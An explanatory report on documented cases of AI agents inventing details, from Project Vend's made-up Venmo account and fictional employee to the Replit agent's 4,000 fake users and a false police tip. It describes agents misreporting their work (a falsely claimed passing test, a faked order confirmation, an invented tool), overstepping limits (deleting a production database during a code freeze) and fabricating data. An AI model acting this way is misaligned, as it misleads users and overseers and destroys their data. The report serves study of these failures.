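# Reported cases of AI agents inventing payment details, user records, figures and contacts

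## What does it mean for an agent to invent a detail?

In 2025, an AI model running a small shop in a San Francisco office told customers, for a time, to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. Anthropic, which built the model and housed the shop, listed the mistake under "Hallucinating important details" in its review of the experiment.

The model was working as an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser, a database or a shell (a computer's command line), over many steps and with little supervision. A language model by itself only produces text, by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. The shop's agent could search the web, write emails, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout. Agents doing such work sometimes lack information they need. They may ask for it, report the gap, or write down something plausible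 and carry on. In the last case, the invented detail can end up in a customer's chat window or a police file.

An agent receives a system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, before any user speaks to it. It then acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests with fields that the agent must fill in, such as the recipient of an email. The transcript is the stored record of what the agent read, wrote and did in one run, and anyone checking later what information the agent had must look there.

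An agent that runs for weeks cannot hold all of this at once. Anthropic gave the shop's agent a tool for keeping notes because the full history would have overwhelmed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. Notes and summaries leave out details, including the fact that a value is a placeholder, a stand-in that someone means to replace later. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes this happening in the AI Village, a long-running project in which models from several companies, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals. OpenAI's o3 model got stuck while setting up a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password. It produced such placeholders more often than the other models in the Village and later lost track of the fact that they were fake.

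An invented detail is a specific value (an account, name, number, address, record or source) that the agent produced without any input or observation to support it. The usual term, hallucination, is broader and covers almost any false statement from a model, including a misremembered date in a chat answer. Whether a detail is invented depends on where it came from, so an address the agent made up is invented even if it happens to exist. The term implies nothing about intent.

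### From an empty field to an act

A developer who gives an agent a tool defines it with a name, a plain-language description and a schema. The schema lists, in machine-readable form, the tool's fields, the type of value each one takes, and which ones the agent must fill in. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a weather tool with one required field, the location. The model writes a call with that field filled in, and the developer's software, not the model, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text.

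The guide also covers the case where a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. Claude Opus, the larger model, is much more likely than Claude Sonnet to notice that the location is missing and ask for it. Sonnet might ask, or it might supply a value, as in the guide's sample call, which sets the location to "New York, NY" and the unit to Fahrenheit. Nothing the user wrote indicated New York, so a user in Leeds would get a forecast that is accurate but for the wrong city. Anthropic's *Define tools* similarly warns that the small Haiku models "may infer missing parameters". Developers can also prevent the model from asking first, with a setting that forces it to call a tool without writing any ordinary text before the call.

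When an agent invents details for an email, the consequences reach other people. Suppose an agent has to tell the director of a small charity about a new website. Its email tool requires a recipient ("to"), a subject and a body. From the charity's web page, the agent has learned the director's name, Maria Lopez, and the charity's domain, example.org, but it has not found an email address.

1. The "to" field is mandatory, so the agent cannot send anything while it stays empty.
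2. The model writes a likely-looking string. Many organisations build staff addresses from a first name, a full stop and a surname, and the model's training text contains a great many of them. Out comes maria.lopez@example.org.
3. The tool checks the format. It finds some characters, an @ sign and a domain, with no stray spaces, and accepts the address. It has no list of the charity's staff to compare it with.
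4. The message leaves, and the tool returns a line such as "message sent". That line is correct, and it tells the agent nothing about whether Maria Lopez has a mailbox of that name.

If the mailbox does not exist, a mail server normally sends a bounce, an automatic notice of failed delivery, to an inbox that the agent may not open again. If it does exist, the message reaches Maria Lopez or somebody else. Either way, the address now appears beside the word "sent" in the transcript and perhaps in the agent's notes. Later in the same run, the agent can reuse the address as though it had copied it from a web page.

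An agent can invent a detail even when all of its software works as intended. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation of a feature that makes a model's output follow a schema, promises developers that they need not worry about the model leaving out a required field. That promise covers only the form of the output. One example in the documentation is a schema for extracting the title, authors, abstract and keywords of a research paper. The sample answer describes an obviously fictional paper on interstellar navigation by "Dr. Stella Voyager" and two colleagues, and it satisfies the schema as fully as a real paper would. A rule against empty fields can even make invention more likely, because a model with no author to report still has to put something in the author field unless the developer has provided for an answer like "unknown".

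Stricter checking works where the permitted values form a short, known list, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* has an entry headed "Claude invents tool parameters", and its remedies cover fields that are absent from the schema and values outside a fixed list. They do not cover a well-formed address that belongs to nobody. The shop's agent dealt with customers over the chat platform Slack, where an account name in a free-text message would not normally go through even a format check.

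The harm an invented detail causes depends on what the agent's tool can actually do. The shop's email tool, which Anthropic and its partner built for the experiment, could not send real emails, so a message to an invented address would not have reached a stranger. The agent's tool call would have looked the same if the tool could send real emails.

### Copying errors, false identities and test data

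An invented detail has no original in the transcript to compare it with. This makes it different from a copying error, such as reading invoice number 4471 and typing 4417, which a reader can find and correct by checking the transcript.

Over a long run, the line between misreporting a real event and inventing one can blur. One of the Village's agents told a charity that the aid organisation Heifer International had tested the loading speed of a web tool the agents were promoting. The test was real, but o3 had carried it out, and Heifer had declined the tool. Some tens of emails later, another agent was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was "deploying globally", a claim that no longer corresponded to any real event.

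A deliberate false identity differs in another way, because the agent has the correct answer available and writes a different one. For example, an agent may sign up to a website as a human because its operator told it to or because the site blocks bots. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, catalogues this sort of deliberate conduct in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalogue holds 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and METR scores each for deception and overreach. There is seldom comparable evidence that an agent invented a detail on purpose. Tekofsky reports that the Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without finding one that stated an intent to lie in its chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts) and then lied. A model could intend to lie without writing that down, however, and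 Tekofsky leaves open whether the falsehoods were innocent. False identities are not always deliberate. The shop's agent at one point promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic could not say what had triggered this.

Synthetic data are made-up records. A programmer can use them to test whether a customer database can handle a thousand entries without using the records of real customers. This is legitimate as long as the made-up records are labeled and kept apart from real ones. Without the label, they become invented details. Something like this may have happened in July 2026, when a Claude model under test sent a made-up sighting to the Philadelphia police. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic said the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". But the police form was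 live, and the text was written in the first person and not marked as an example.

### What to ask about each case

The first step is to identify the missing input, which is the fact, file, record or permission that the agent needed for a correct value but did not have or did not look up. The remedy depends on whether the agent could have obtained it. The shop did take payments through Venmo, so a correct account existed and somebody could have supplied it. A charity director's address may not be on any public page, in which case the only correct options are to leave the email unsent or find another route.

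It is harder to establish why the agent filled the gap itself. The transcript shows what it wrote and sometimes its reasoning beforehand, but that reasoning may explain little. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 put made-up engagement numbers into emails about a puzzle game, its chain of thought contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which gives the numbers' purpose but not their source. Explanations that an agent offers later are even weaker evidence. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was building an app with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. He complained of fake data and said that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". Such an admission is poor evidence of what produced the data, because the same model wrote it in reply to an accusation.

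The discovery delay is the time between an agent inventing a detail and a person recognising that it was invented. For the Philadelphia tip, it was 72 days by Novaknown's dates, from the tip's submission on 18 July to Anthropic's discovery of it in test logs on 28 September.

### How good the evidence is

The accounts based most directly on transcripts come from the operator, the company or person that runs the agent and holds its logs. They include Anthropic's review of the shop, Tekofsky's article on the Village, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers a group of incidents that included the police tip. An operator can check what the agent wrote, but it also decides what to publish, often about its own product. In the 2026 report, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request,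 and gave less detail about each case as a result. It judged the real-world impact minimal. METR took 21 of its 44 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes with each new model. METR warns that public material on an incident is often very limited, and that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

A user's public posts are weaker evidence than the operator's logs, because a user sees only what the product displays. In Lemkin's case, that included the agent's own statements about what it had done. His posts are still more valuable than a later recollection, because he began posting about his project on 11 July 2025, while it was under way.

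The reliability of a press account depends on its sources. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) draws on Lemkin's blog, Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* on his posts, and Cybernews on his video, so all three articles rely on Lemkin for the claim about fictional people. The Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) is stronger because a second party, the Philadelphia police, checked the website's tip records after Anthropic notified them and found the submission marked as spam.

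Retellings are the weakest grade of evidence because they add no first-hand knowledge and sometimes add a motive. Cybernews relayed Lemkin's claim that the agent had generated fake data to conceal bugs, and Gizmodo reported that the agent had invented people by day four of the project. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor labelled "AI generated", describes the agent deleting the database and then fabricating data "to cover up the error". This account is tidier than those in the press, which is a reason to trust it less. Novaknown's article is also a retelling, but it is useful because it quotes the wording of the false sighting from Anthropic's report.

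The main cases of 2025 and 2026 rest on evidence of these grades:

| Date | System | Detail invented | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, running an office shop | A Venmo account for customers' payments | Operator's own account (Anthropic) |
| 31 March 2025 | The same agent | A conversation with "Sarah", a supposed employee of the shop's partner company | Operator's own account (Anthropic) |
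| July 2025 | Replit's coding agent | 4,000 fictional users | User's public claims, relayed by the press (Cybernews) |
| 2025 | OpenAI's o3, in the AI Village | Account credentials, a human being named Alex Doe, the result of a vote | Operator's own account (Tekofsky) |
| Late 2025 | Four Claude models, in the AI Village | Most of the addresses on about 300 attempted emails | Operator's own account (Tekofsky) |
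| Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, in the AI Village | Testimonials and engagement numbers for a puzzle game | Operator's own account (Tekofsky) |
| 18 July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test on random web pages | A sighting in an unsolved homicide | Operator's own report (Anthropic) and a press account with a police statement (Fortune) |

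## Why did the AI running an office shop name a payment account that did not exist?

The invented Venmo account dates from the first phase of Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic ran for about a month in spring 2025. Its partner was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April. The agent was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. Andon Labs had tested models on a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench, and the two companies wanted to see how a model would manage a real business over weeks with little human help.

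### How the shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop made up of a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent decided what to stock and when to reorder, and its customers were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs did the physical work and charged the shop by the hour. They also acted as its wholesalers, though nobody made this clear to the agent.

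Andon Labs built the first version in about three days. In a 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recalled reusing almost all of the Vending-Bench code and replacing only the simulated parts, such as the sales. They expected the agent to study which snacks sold well and adjust its stock. Instead, employees used Slack to order things the shop did not carry. The founders had not designed the shop to take orders, and Backlund said it got a Venmo account so that people could pay. They were recalling these events a year later and made at least one mistake, as Petersson named the model as Sonnet 3.5.

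The agent probably could not directly see the account that received customers' money. Backlund said in August 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, that the agent's "bank account" was an entry in Andon Labs' own database, which showed what customers had paid. He also said customers were paying by card, so he may have been describing a later arrangement than the one in the spring.

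### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic described the payment episode in one sentence. The shop received payments through Venmo, but the agent "for a time instructed customers to remit payment to an account that it hallucinated". Anthropic did not publish the account name, the dates or any of the messages. It did not say how many customers received the wrong details, whether any of them sent money, who noticed the mistake or how it ended. It also did not say whether anyone had checked that the account was unused, which matters because a made-up username can happen to belong to a stranger.

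The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME, or to around $770, according to Inc. *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mentions losses of over $200 and the non-existent account in the same sentence, so a reader could easily assume that the account caused the losses. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall to metal cubes that the agent sold for less than it had paid. TIME counted about 40 of them, made of tungsten. Misdirected payments may have added to the loss, but nothing published shows that they did.

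Some retellings reverse the direction of the money. In *What Is Claude?*, a 2026 New Yorker article, Lewis-Kraus wrote that the agent had cash-flow problems partly because it kept making payments to a Venmo account it had hallucinated. Futurism also had the agent sending money to the wrong account. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's list of the agent's tools, none of which could pay anyone. According to *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic still gave the agent no payment interface in the next phase, so that it would have to check with a human before buying anything. Lewis-Kraus visited the office in May 2025 and could have heard something that Anthropic left out, but he more likely misread the original sentence.

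### Did the agent have the real account name?

Becker (2025), a trade journalist, wrote in *Can AI run a successful vending business?* that the agent sent customers to an imagined Venmo address "instead of the one created". Backlund's recollection supports the claim that a real account existed, but neither Becker nor Backlund says that anyone told the agent what it was called.

Anthropic published an excerpt from the agent's system prompt. It has seven blanks for the operators to fill in:

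- the opening balance
- the agent's name and email address
- the addresses of the storage site and the vending machine
- Andon Labs' hourly fee and email address

None of these is a payment account, and the excerpt does not mention Venmo. The account may have appeared in the rest of the system prompt, which is unpublished. The agent could have asked Andon Labs, since according to the excerpt the company charges for physical labour "but you can ask questions for free".

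There are three plausible reasons why the agent did not use the correct account name.

**Staff may never have given the agent the account details.** The simulated customers in Vending-Bench did not need a Venmo account, so the code that Andon Labs reused probably had no place for one. Staff could have opened the account and shown it to customers without telling the agent. Neither Anthropic nor Backlund says when the account was opened, so the agent may even have started taking orders before it existed. If an employee then asked on Slack how to pay, the agent would never have seen the details it was being asked for.

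**The agent may have received the account name and later lost it.** Vending-Bench used a sliding window at the time, so the model saw only its most recent history. If the shop inherited this with the rest of the code, an account name sent over Slack in the first week could have been out of view by the third, unless the agent had saved it in its notes. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers a larger group of shops, reports that agents made some false statements to customers because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window.

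**The agent may have had the account name and not looked it up.** Andon Labs also reports that agents sometimes fail to use a tool to check a claim. If that happened here, the name would have been in the agent's notes or an old email, and the agent would have answered a customer without opening either.

The published evidence does not rule out any of these explanations. The first has slightly more support, because the account is missing from the excerpt and Backlund describes Venmo as a late addition. The other two require that the agent had been given the name, which no source reports. Anthropic could probably settle the question by searching the transcript for the real account name. If the name never appears before the first wrong message, nobody had supplied it. If it does, Anthropic would still need to check whether it was in the model's context window at that moment or saved somewhere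 the agent could have looked.

### Sarah, Evergreen Terrace and the security meeting

The same agent invented several other things between 31 March and 1 April, which Anthropic describes in much more detail. On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

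Lewis-Kraus reports that the agent also claimed to have phoned Andon Labs' main office to complain about an employee's unprofessional tone. Backlund replied that the agent had hallucinated the call and that the company had no main office.

The next morning, the agent promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry goods, the agent tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Petersson recalled in the Cognitive Revolution interview that someone then asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Soon afterwards, the agent's notes described a meeting with Anthropic security that had not taken place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a prank, to believe it was a person. The agent gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop. Petersson estimated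 that the episode lasted more than 36 hours.

Judging by the published excerpt, Sarah and the street address, like the Venmo account, each filled a gap in what the agent had been told. The excerpt mentions "the kind humans at Andon Labs" and includes an email address for them, but no individual's name and no address for the company's premises. Petersson suggested that the Simpsons' address came up because it appears so often on the internet, which would fit the way a model completes an email address. Andon Labs could have told the agent the name of the real Venmo account, but it had no main office, and so no correct address to give.

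The invented Venmo account was also harder to recognise than the invented employee, Sarah. The agent mentioned Sarah to the company that supposedly employed her, where an employee could see the mistake immediately, but a customer who received a Venmo username on Slack had no obvious reason to doubt it.

The security meeting gave the agent a reason for its own strange behaviour rather than filling a gap. After writing this reason down, the agent acted as though it were true. Petersson speculated that the text of the meeting notes happened to counteract whatever earlier text had kept the agent in its human role, though he said he was no expert on this. Anthropic could not explain why the agent recovered.

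The meeting shows that an invention could get into the notes the agent relied on for facts such as its cash balance. If the agent had also saved the false Venmo account there, it could have copied the name into repeated replies. That would explain how a single guess became a mistake that lasted "for a time", but Anthropic has not published the notes that would confirm it.

### Payments and purchases in later shops

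By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. The machines had made more than $14,000 in sales, and their agents used six models. Neither Andon Labs' safety report nor Anthropic's report on the second phase describes another invented payment account. In that phase, the San Francisco agent had a tool for generating payment links.

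Later shops lost money for other reasons. When The Wall Street Journal let a Claude-based agent run a machine in its offices, the agent repeatedly set prices to zero and approved inappropriate purchases, according to the AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page. Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so their wages do not depend on the agent getting payment details right.

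The closest later cases involve buying goods. In one of the 2025 shops, Backlund asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent replied that it had a script that logged into Andon Labs' business account with saved credentials, filled the cart and stopped before the final click. No such script existed. When Backlund asked for the tool's name and inputs, the agent called it "amz_cart_stager" and said that it took a product number, quantity, delivery address and delivery speed, and returned a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes. When he warned the agent that it might be shut down for lying, it offered to stop preparing carts but never admitted that it could not prepare them.

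With each question, Backlund asked for a detail that could not exist, and the agent invented one. Its answers became more specific, which could have made them more convincing to someone who did not know what tools the agent had. The invented details could not lead to an order by themselves, because a person had to make every final purchase.

Backlund described another case to the Cognitive Revolution. He said agents would assure customers that an order was on its way before contacting the supplier. When he and Petersson confronted one agent and asked for the order confirmation, it sent itself a fake confirmation email and forwarded it to them. Backlund was reluctant to call this outright deception, though his interviewer thought it came close. There is no comparable evidence in the Venmo case, because Anthropic published nothing about what the agent did when someone challenged the payment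 account.

Andon Labs published the agent's reasoning for two other cases of invented details, both involving gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. In each case, the reasoning shows that the model had identified the missing information before inventing it. Petersson asked one agent who made sure that prices were fair, and it described a pricing team of four. When he asked for their names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it did not have any and should "not fabricate real names", then settled on "generic" ones. It sent Petersson a list that began with Alex Martinez, Pricing Lead, and Priya Patel, Procurement Specialist.

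The second request was for the shop's latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the model noted that it did not have the file and considered asking where to find it. It also considered making up a link with a plausible ID, but wrote that it could not guarantee the link was real. It then sent Petersson the made-up link and claimed to have emailed him the PDF. It also told him that the inspection took place on 31 July 2025 and found no fire hazards.

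Andon Labs says that in practically all the deception it found, an agent made up something that did not exist to please a customer. The Venmo account could be another example, since a customer who asks how to pay wants an answer. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a different model, and Anthropic has not published any reasoning from when the model first wrote the account name.

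## How did a coding agent fill a database with fictional people?

A coding agent can make up people by the thousand because it can write and run a program that generates them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin said that Replit's agent had produced about 4,000 fictional people while building an app for him. The agent also deleted the app's production database, which held his real records. Lemkin's own statements mostly indicate that the fake data came first and the deletion days later, but many retellings say the agent deleted the real people and then invented others to hide the loss.

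### What Lemkin was building

Replit's customers describe the software they want in ordinary English, and the agent writes the code, checks it and puts it online. Enthusiasts call this vibe coding. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, gave himself 30 days to build a working app for it. Fast Company, which interviewed Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described the job as building a front end (the part of an app that users see) for a database of business contacts. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces that passage. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

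The contacts were real and covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. These figures come from the agent's own list of what it had destroyed, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr repeated them in its later account of the incident, after Lemkin had recovered the data and could have counted the records himself. The Stack described "production" as a rather grand word for a pet project. SaaStr said it was still "working to build" the app, so the app probably had few or no outside users.

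Before the deletion, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. According to the agent, a file called replit.md contained the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", but nothing in the software prevented a change. A few days later, Lemkin complained that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps, and said the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted this.

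### Did the fake people come before the deletion?

Lemkin numbered the days of the project in his posts on X. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* matches Day 4 with 13 July and Day 8 with 17 July, so Day 1 was 10 July. Rebholz (2025) gives the same start date in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*. The Register dates some posts a day later than LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces several of the posts with their dates. The table uses the earlier dates.

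| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 July | Lemkin starts the project (Rebholz) |
| 4 | 13 July | By this day, the agent has overwritten parts of the app to fix bugs, produced fake reports and invented people (Gizmodo) |
| 7 | 16 July | Lemkin calls Replit the most addictive app he has ever used (The Register); the agent admits to being "lazy and deceptive" (Gizmodo) |
| 8 | 17 July | Lemkin complains of fake data, fake reports and a lie about a unit test (TechTarget); by the end of the day, the agent has deleted the production database (LatestLY) |
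| 9 | 18 July | Lemkin posts the agent's admission, and then the news that a rollback has worked (LatestLY) |
| 11 | 20 July | Masad confirms the deletion and calls it unacceptable (LatestLY) |

Lemkin's complaint from Day 8 is the best evidence that the fake data came before the deletion. He wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports", and that it had lied about a unit test, a small program that checks whether one piece of code gives the right result. TechTarget, The Register and Tom's Hardware all place his complaints about fake data before the deletion, when the database was, as far as anyone knew, still intact.

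The figure of 4,000 is harder to date because it comes from a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, but the video probably describes events before the deletion, including the creation of the 4,000 people. In the extracts that Cybernews quotes, he mentions 80 hours of vibe coding and says the agent lied "all weekend" before admitting it had done so on purpose. He used almost the same words in 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), a podcast episode that SaaStr later summarised. 20VC put the episode's video online at 13:59 UTC on 17 July, early morning in California, and the agent deleted the database at the end of that day. The total of 80 hours is also consistent with an earlier date, because SaaStr put it at more than 100 by the time of the deletion.

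SaaStr's summary complicates this because it lists among the agent's faults that the AI "lied" and deleted Lemkin's entire database, although the episode went online before the well-known deletion. The summary is undated, so SaaStr may have added that line later. Lemkin may also have lost data earlier in the week, which would fit Gizmodo's report that the agent was overwriting the real database with fake entries by Day 4. In that case, some of the fictional people could have replaced real records that the agent had already destroyed, though not the ones it deleted on 17 July.

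What the agent told Lemkin also conflicts with the claim that it added 4,000 fictional people to disguise the loss. When he returned to the project, it said that the database appeared to be empty, but with those records in it the database would have looked full.

SFist and the OECD's incident monitor nevertheless reported that the agent tried to cover up the deletion by fabricating reports and user data. The OECD monitor also wrongly calls the data loss permanent. The Cybernews headline suggests a cover-up of the deletion, but the article does not. None of the three quotes a post in which Lemkin says the fictional users came after the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is more careful, listing the fake data and test results without attributing a motive to the agent.

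Lemkin did accuse the agent of hiding the deletion, which probably explains how the two stories merged. On 18 July he wrote, "Possibly worse, it hid and lied about it," in a thread that Athrappully (2025) quotes at length in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. But the screenshots in the coverage show a different kind of concealment, in which the agent left out its own part in the deletion. It told him the system had worked when he last logged in and that something must have cleared the data since then, and Lemkin later complained that it had used the passive voice.

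### What did Lemkin forbid eleven times?

The Register quotes Lemkin as saying "I explicitly told it eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The quotation comes just after a mention of the 4,000 fictional people, so "this" seems to mean inventing them. Cybernews quotes a similar line from the same video, but after a complaint that the agent had modified code against instructions, so there it seems to mean changing the code. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) reports that the agent ignored 11 separate instructions not to change the code, but gives no reason for choosing that meaning.

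On the podcast, Lemkin complained of watching Replit "overwrite my code on its own without asking me", which slightly supports the reading about code. He may also have meant both, since rewriting a page to display made-up people would change the code and fake the data in a single step.

On either reading, the eleven instructions were not a warning about the production database. On 17 July the agent broke a different instruction, the code freeze, and no source says that Lemkin repeated that one eleven times.

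### From test data to fictional people

Synthetic data would have been normal in an unfinished app like Lemkin's, since an empty contacts page is hard to design. Programmers usually keep such records in a separate copy of the app. A week later, Lemkin told the 20VC podcast that he had learned to keep three servers: preview for trying things out, staging for rehearsing a release and production for real users. In vibe coding apps, he found, "everything shares the same database". Masad's statement supports this. He wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and that Replit was starting to separate development from production.

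Because the database was shared, test records weren't kept separate from real ones, as they usually are. But the 4,000 made-up people would have done little harm if the agent had labelled them and told Lemkin about them. Lemkin said the agent created them without being asked and used fake data to make faults less visible.

Suppose the contacts page should list every executive in Chicago, but a fault in the query (the request that the page sends to the database) means that it returns nothing. The agent can fix the query or report that it couldn't. It can also write a list of invented executives into the page's code, and the page will then look finished to a customer who judges the app by its appearance. Lemkin said later that developers catch this sort of thing with "one little test", while business people do not see how agents work.

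In this example, the real rows exist, and the agent lacks only a working query to get them onto the page. In the cover-up version, the rows themselves would be missing, because the agent would be refilling a table it had just emptied. The fault behind the 4,000 fictional people remains unknown. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the entire sequence of events.

It is also unclear where the fictional people were stored. The Register describes a database of 4,000 fictional people, which sounds separate from the real one, while Gizmodo describes fake entries replacing real data. When the agent later listed what it had deleted, it included only 1,206 executives. The fictional people were stored elsewhere or already gone by then, unless the agent left them out of its count.

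Gizmodo adds that the agent built a parallel, fake algorithm to make the system appear to work. This is harder to excuse as ordinary test data than made-up contacts, which can help a programmer test an algorithm, because a fake algorithm replaces what needs testing. The agent lacked a working calculation, and the fake algorithm may have produced some of the fake reports, though Lemkin did not say so.

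### A passed test and an impossible rollback

For the unit tests, the agent lacked a passing result. It may never have run the tests, in which case it invented the result. Or it may have run them, seen them fail and reported a pass, which would be a false report rather than an invented detail, because the correct result would have been in its transcript. Lemkin wrote that he caught the false claim when the app's batch processing (a job that works through many records at once) failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. That failure shows that something in the app was broken, but not whether the agent had run the tests.

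Running the tests may have been dangerous in any case. Test programs often clear a database and refill it with known records before they begin, which destroys real data unless the tests use a separate copy. The Register reports that Lemkin eventually found that Replit could not guarantee it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not support databases and was impossible in this case anyway because the agent had destroyed all the database versions. On 18 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune and Gizmodo credit him with recovering the data, whereas Fast Company credits Replit. Both could be right, since Lemkin could have himself used the company's backup feature, which Masad described as a "one-click restore for your entire project state".

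Masad also said the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, and he promised a change that would make it search Replit's guides. SFist reports that Replit called the false claim a hallucination. The agent could have expressed uncertainty about whether a rollback would work, and Lemkin would have lost nothing by trying one. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding a contact list that he could still restore.

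But the missing documentation explains only half of what the agent told him. A manual could have corrected its claim about which data the rollback feature covers. The agent also said it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, which was a claim about its own actions that no manual could have corrected. The successful rollback showed that at least one version had survived.

### What is the agent's confession worth?

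Press coverage relied heavily on the agent's admissions, and Lemkin's questions shaped those admissions. He asked whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze", according to Tom's Hardware. In the reply that LatestLY quotes, the agent repeated the accusation almost word for word, saying yes, it had "deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze".

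80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a longer explanation from the agent. The agent said it had run the command "npm run db:push" because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. It said it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a tool for managing databases from code, had reported "No changes detected". Drizzle's push command alters a database's tables to match the definitions in the code.

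This explanation is inconsistent. If the database was already empty when the agent ran the command, the command cannot have caused the loss. If Drizzle found no changes to make, the command should not have deleted anything. Lemkin's first angry post is also consistent with an earlier loss, since he asked whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". The agent may have misread a failed query as an empty database, or it may have run the destructive command earlier and named the wrong one when he questioned it, but only Replit's logs could settle this.

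Only some of the confession's claims can be checked against the session log. When a model explains something it did earlier in a session, it can draw on the session's text, including the commands and their output, so it can correctly report that it ran a particular command. But the text doesn't record the internal computation that made the model choose that command over another. People often write "I panicked" after an accident, and models learn from what people write. Torsten Volk, an analyst who spoke to TechTarget, said that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'", which is a fair description of the "I panicked" claim.

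The agent also admitted to more damage than it had done. It claimed to have destroyed versions of the database that still existed, and said it had "destroyed months of work", although the app was eight days old. The contact list may well have been older, but the agent did not say it meant the list. 80 Level then reported as fact that Lemkin had spent months on the database. When Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it gave itself 95, which was not based on any measurement.

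Lemkin had probably been pressing the agent before it "finally" admitted to lying on purpose. He also had it write an apology letter to Replit's team, then complained that the letter was "full of half truths" and left out the worst facts. He took this as more deception, but the agent's account may equally have depended on his latest prompt, coming out mild when he asked for an apology and severe when he accused it.

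No public log shows the agent seeing a test fail, writing that the user should not find out and then reporting a pass. Such a log would be better evidence of intent. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", so Replit had not yet established the cause when the story spread. He confirmed the deletion, and his company could examine its own systems, so the evidence for it does not depend on the agent's word. The 4,000 fictional people have no such confirmation, and the figure still comes from Lemkin's video.

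Within days, Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found that "it was wrong". He presumably meant that the data was still recoverable, since Masad had already confirmed the deletion.

Lemkin also gave a theory on the podcast about why the agent made things up. He said that Claude tries the first time you ask for something, begins to cheat the second time, and "makes stuff up" the third. This was one user's impression after about ten days, and he did not say he had counted any cases. It is still a more plausible explanation than panic, because the agent could read in its transcript that a customer was asking again for a feature it had failed to fix. Lemkin advised opening a new window and starting a new agent after three requests.

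## Why did agents sending outreach emails make up the addresses?

In the AI Village, agents trying to reach real charities and journalists sent emails to addresses they had made up. Four Claude models tried to send about 300 such emails over two weeks in the autumn of 2025. They did not have the correct addresses, Gmail accepted plausible ones, and the agents treated each message sent as progress.

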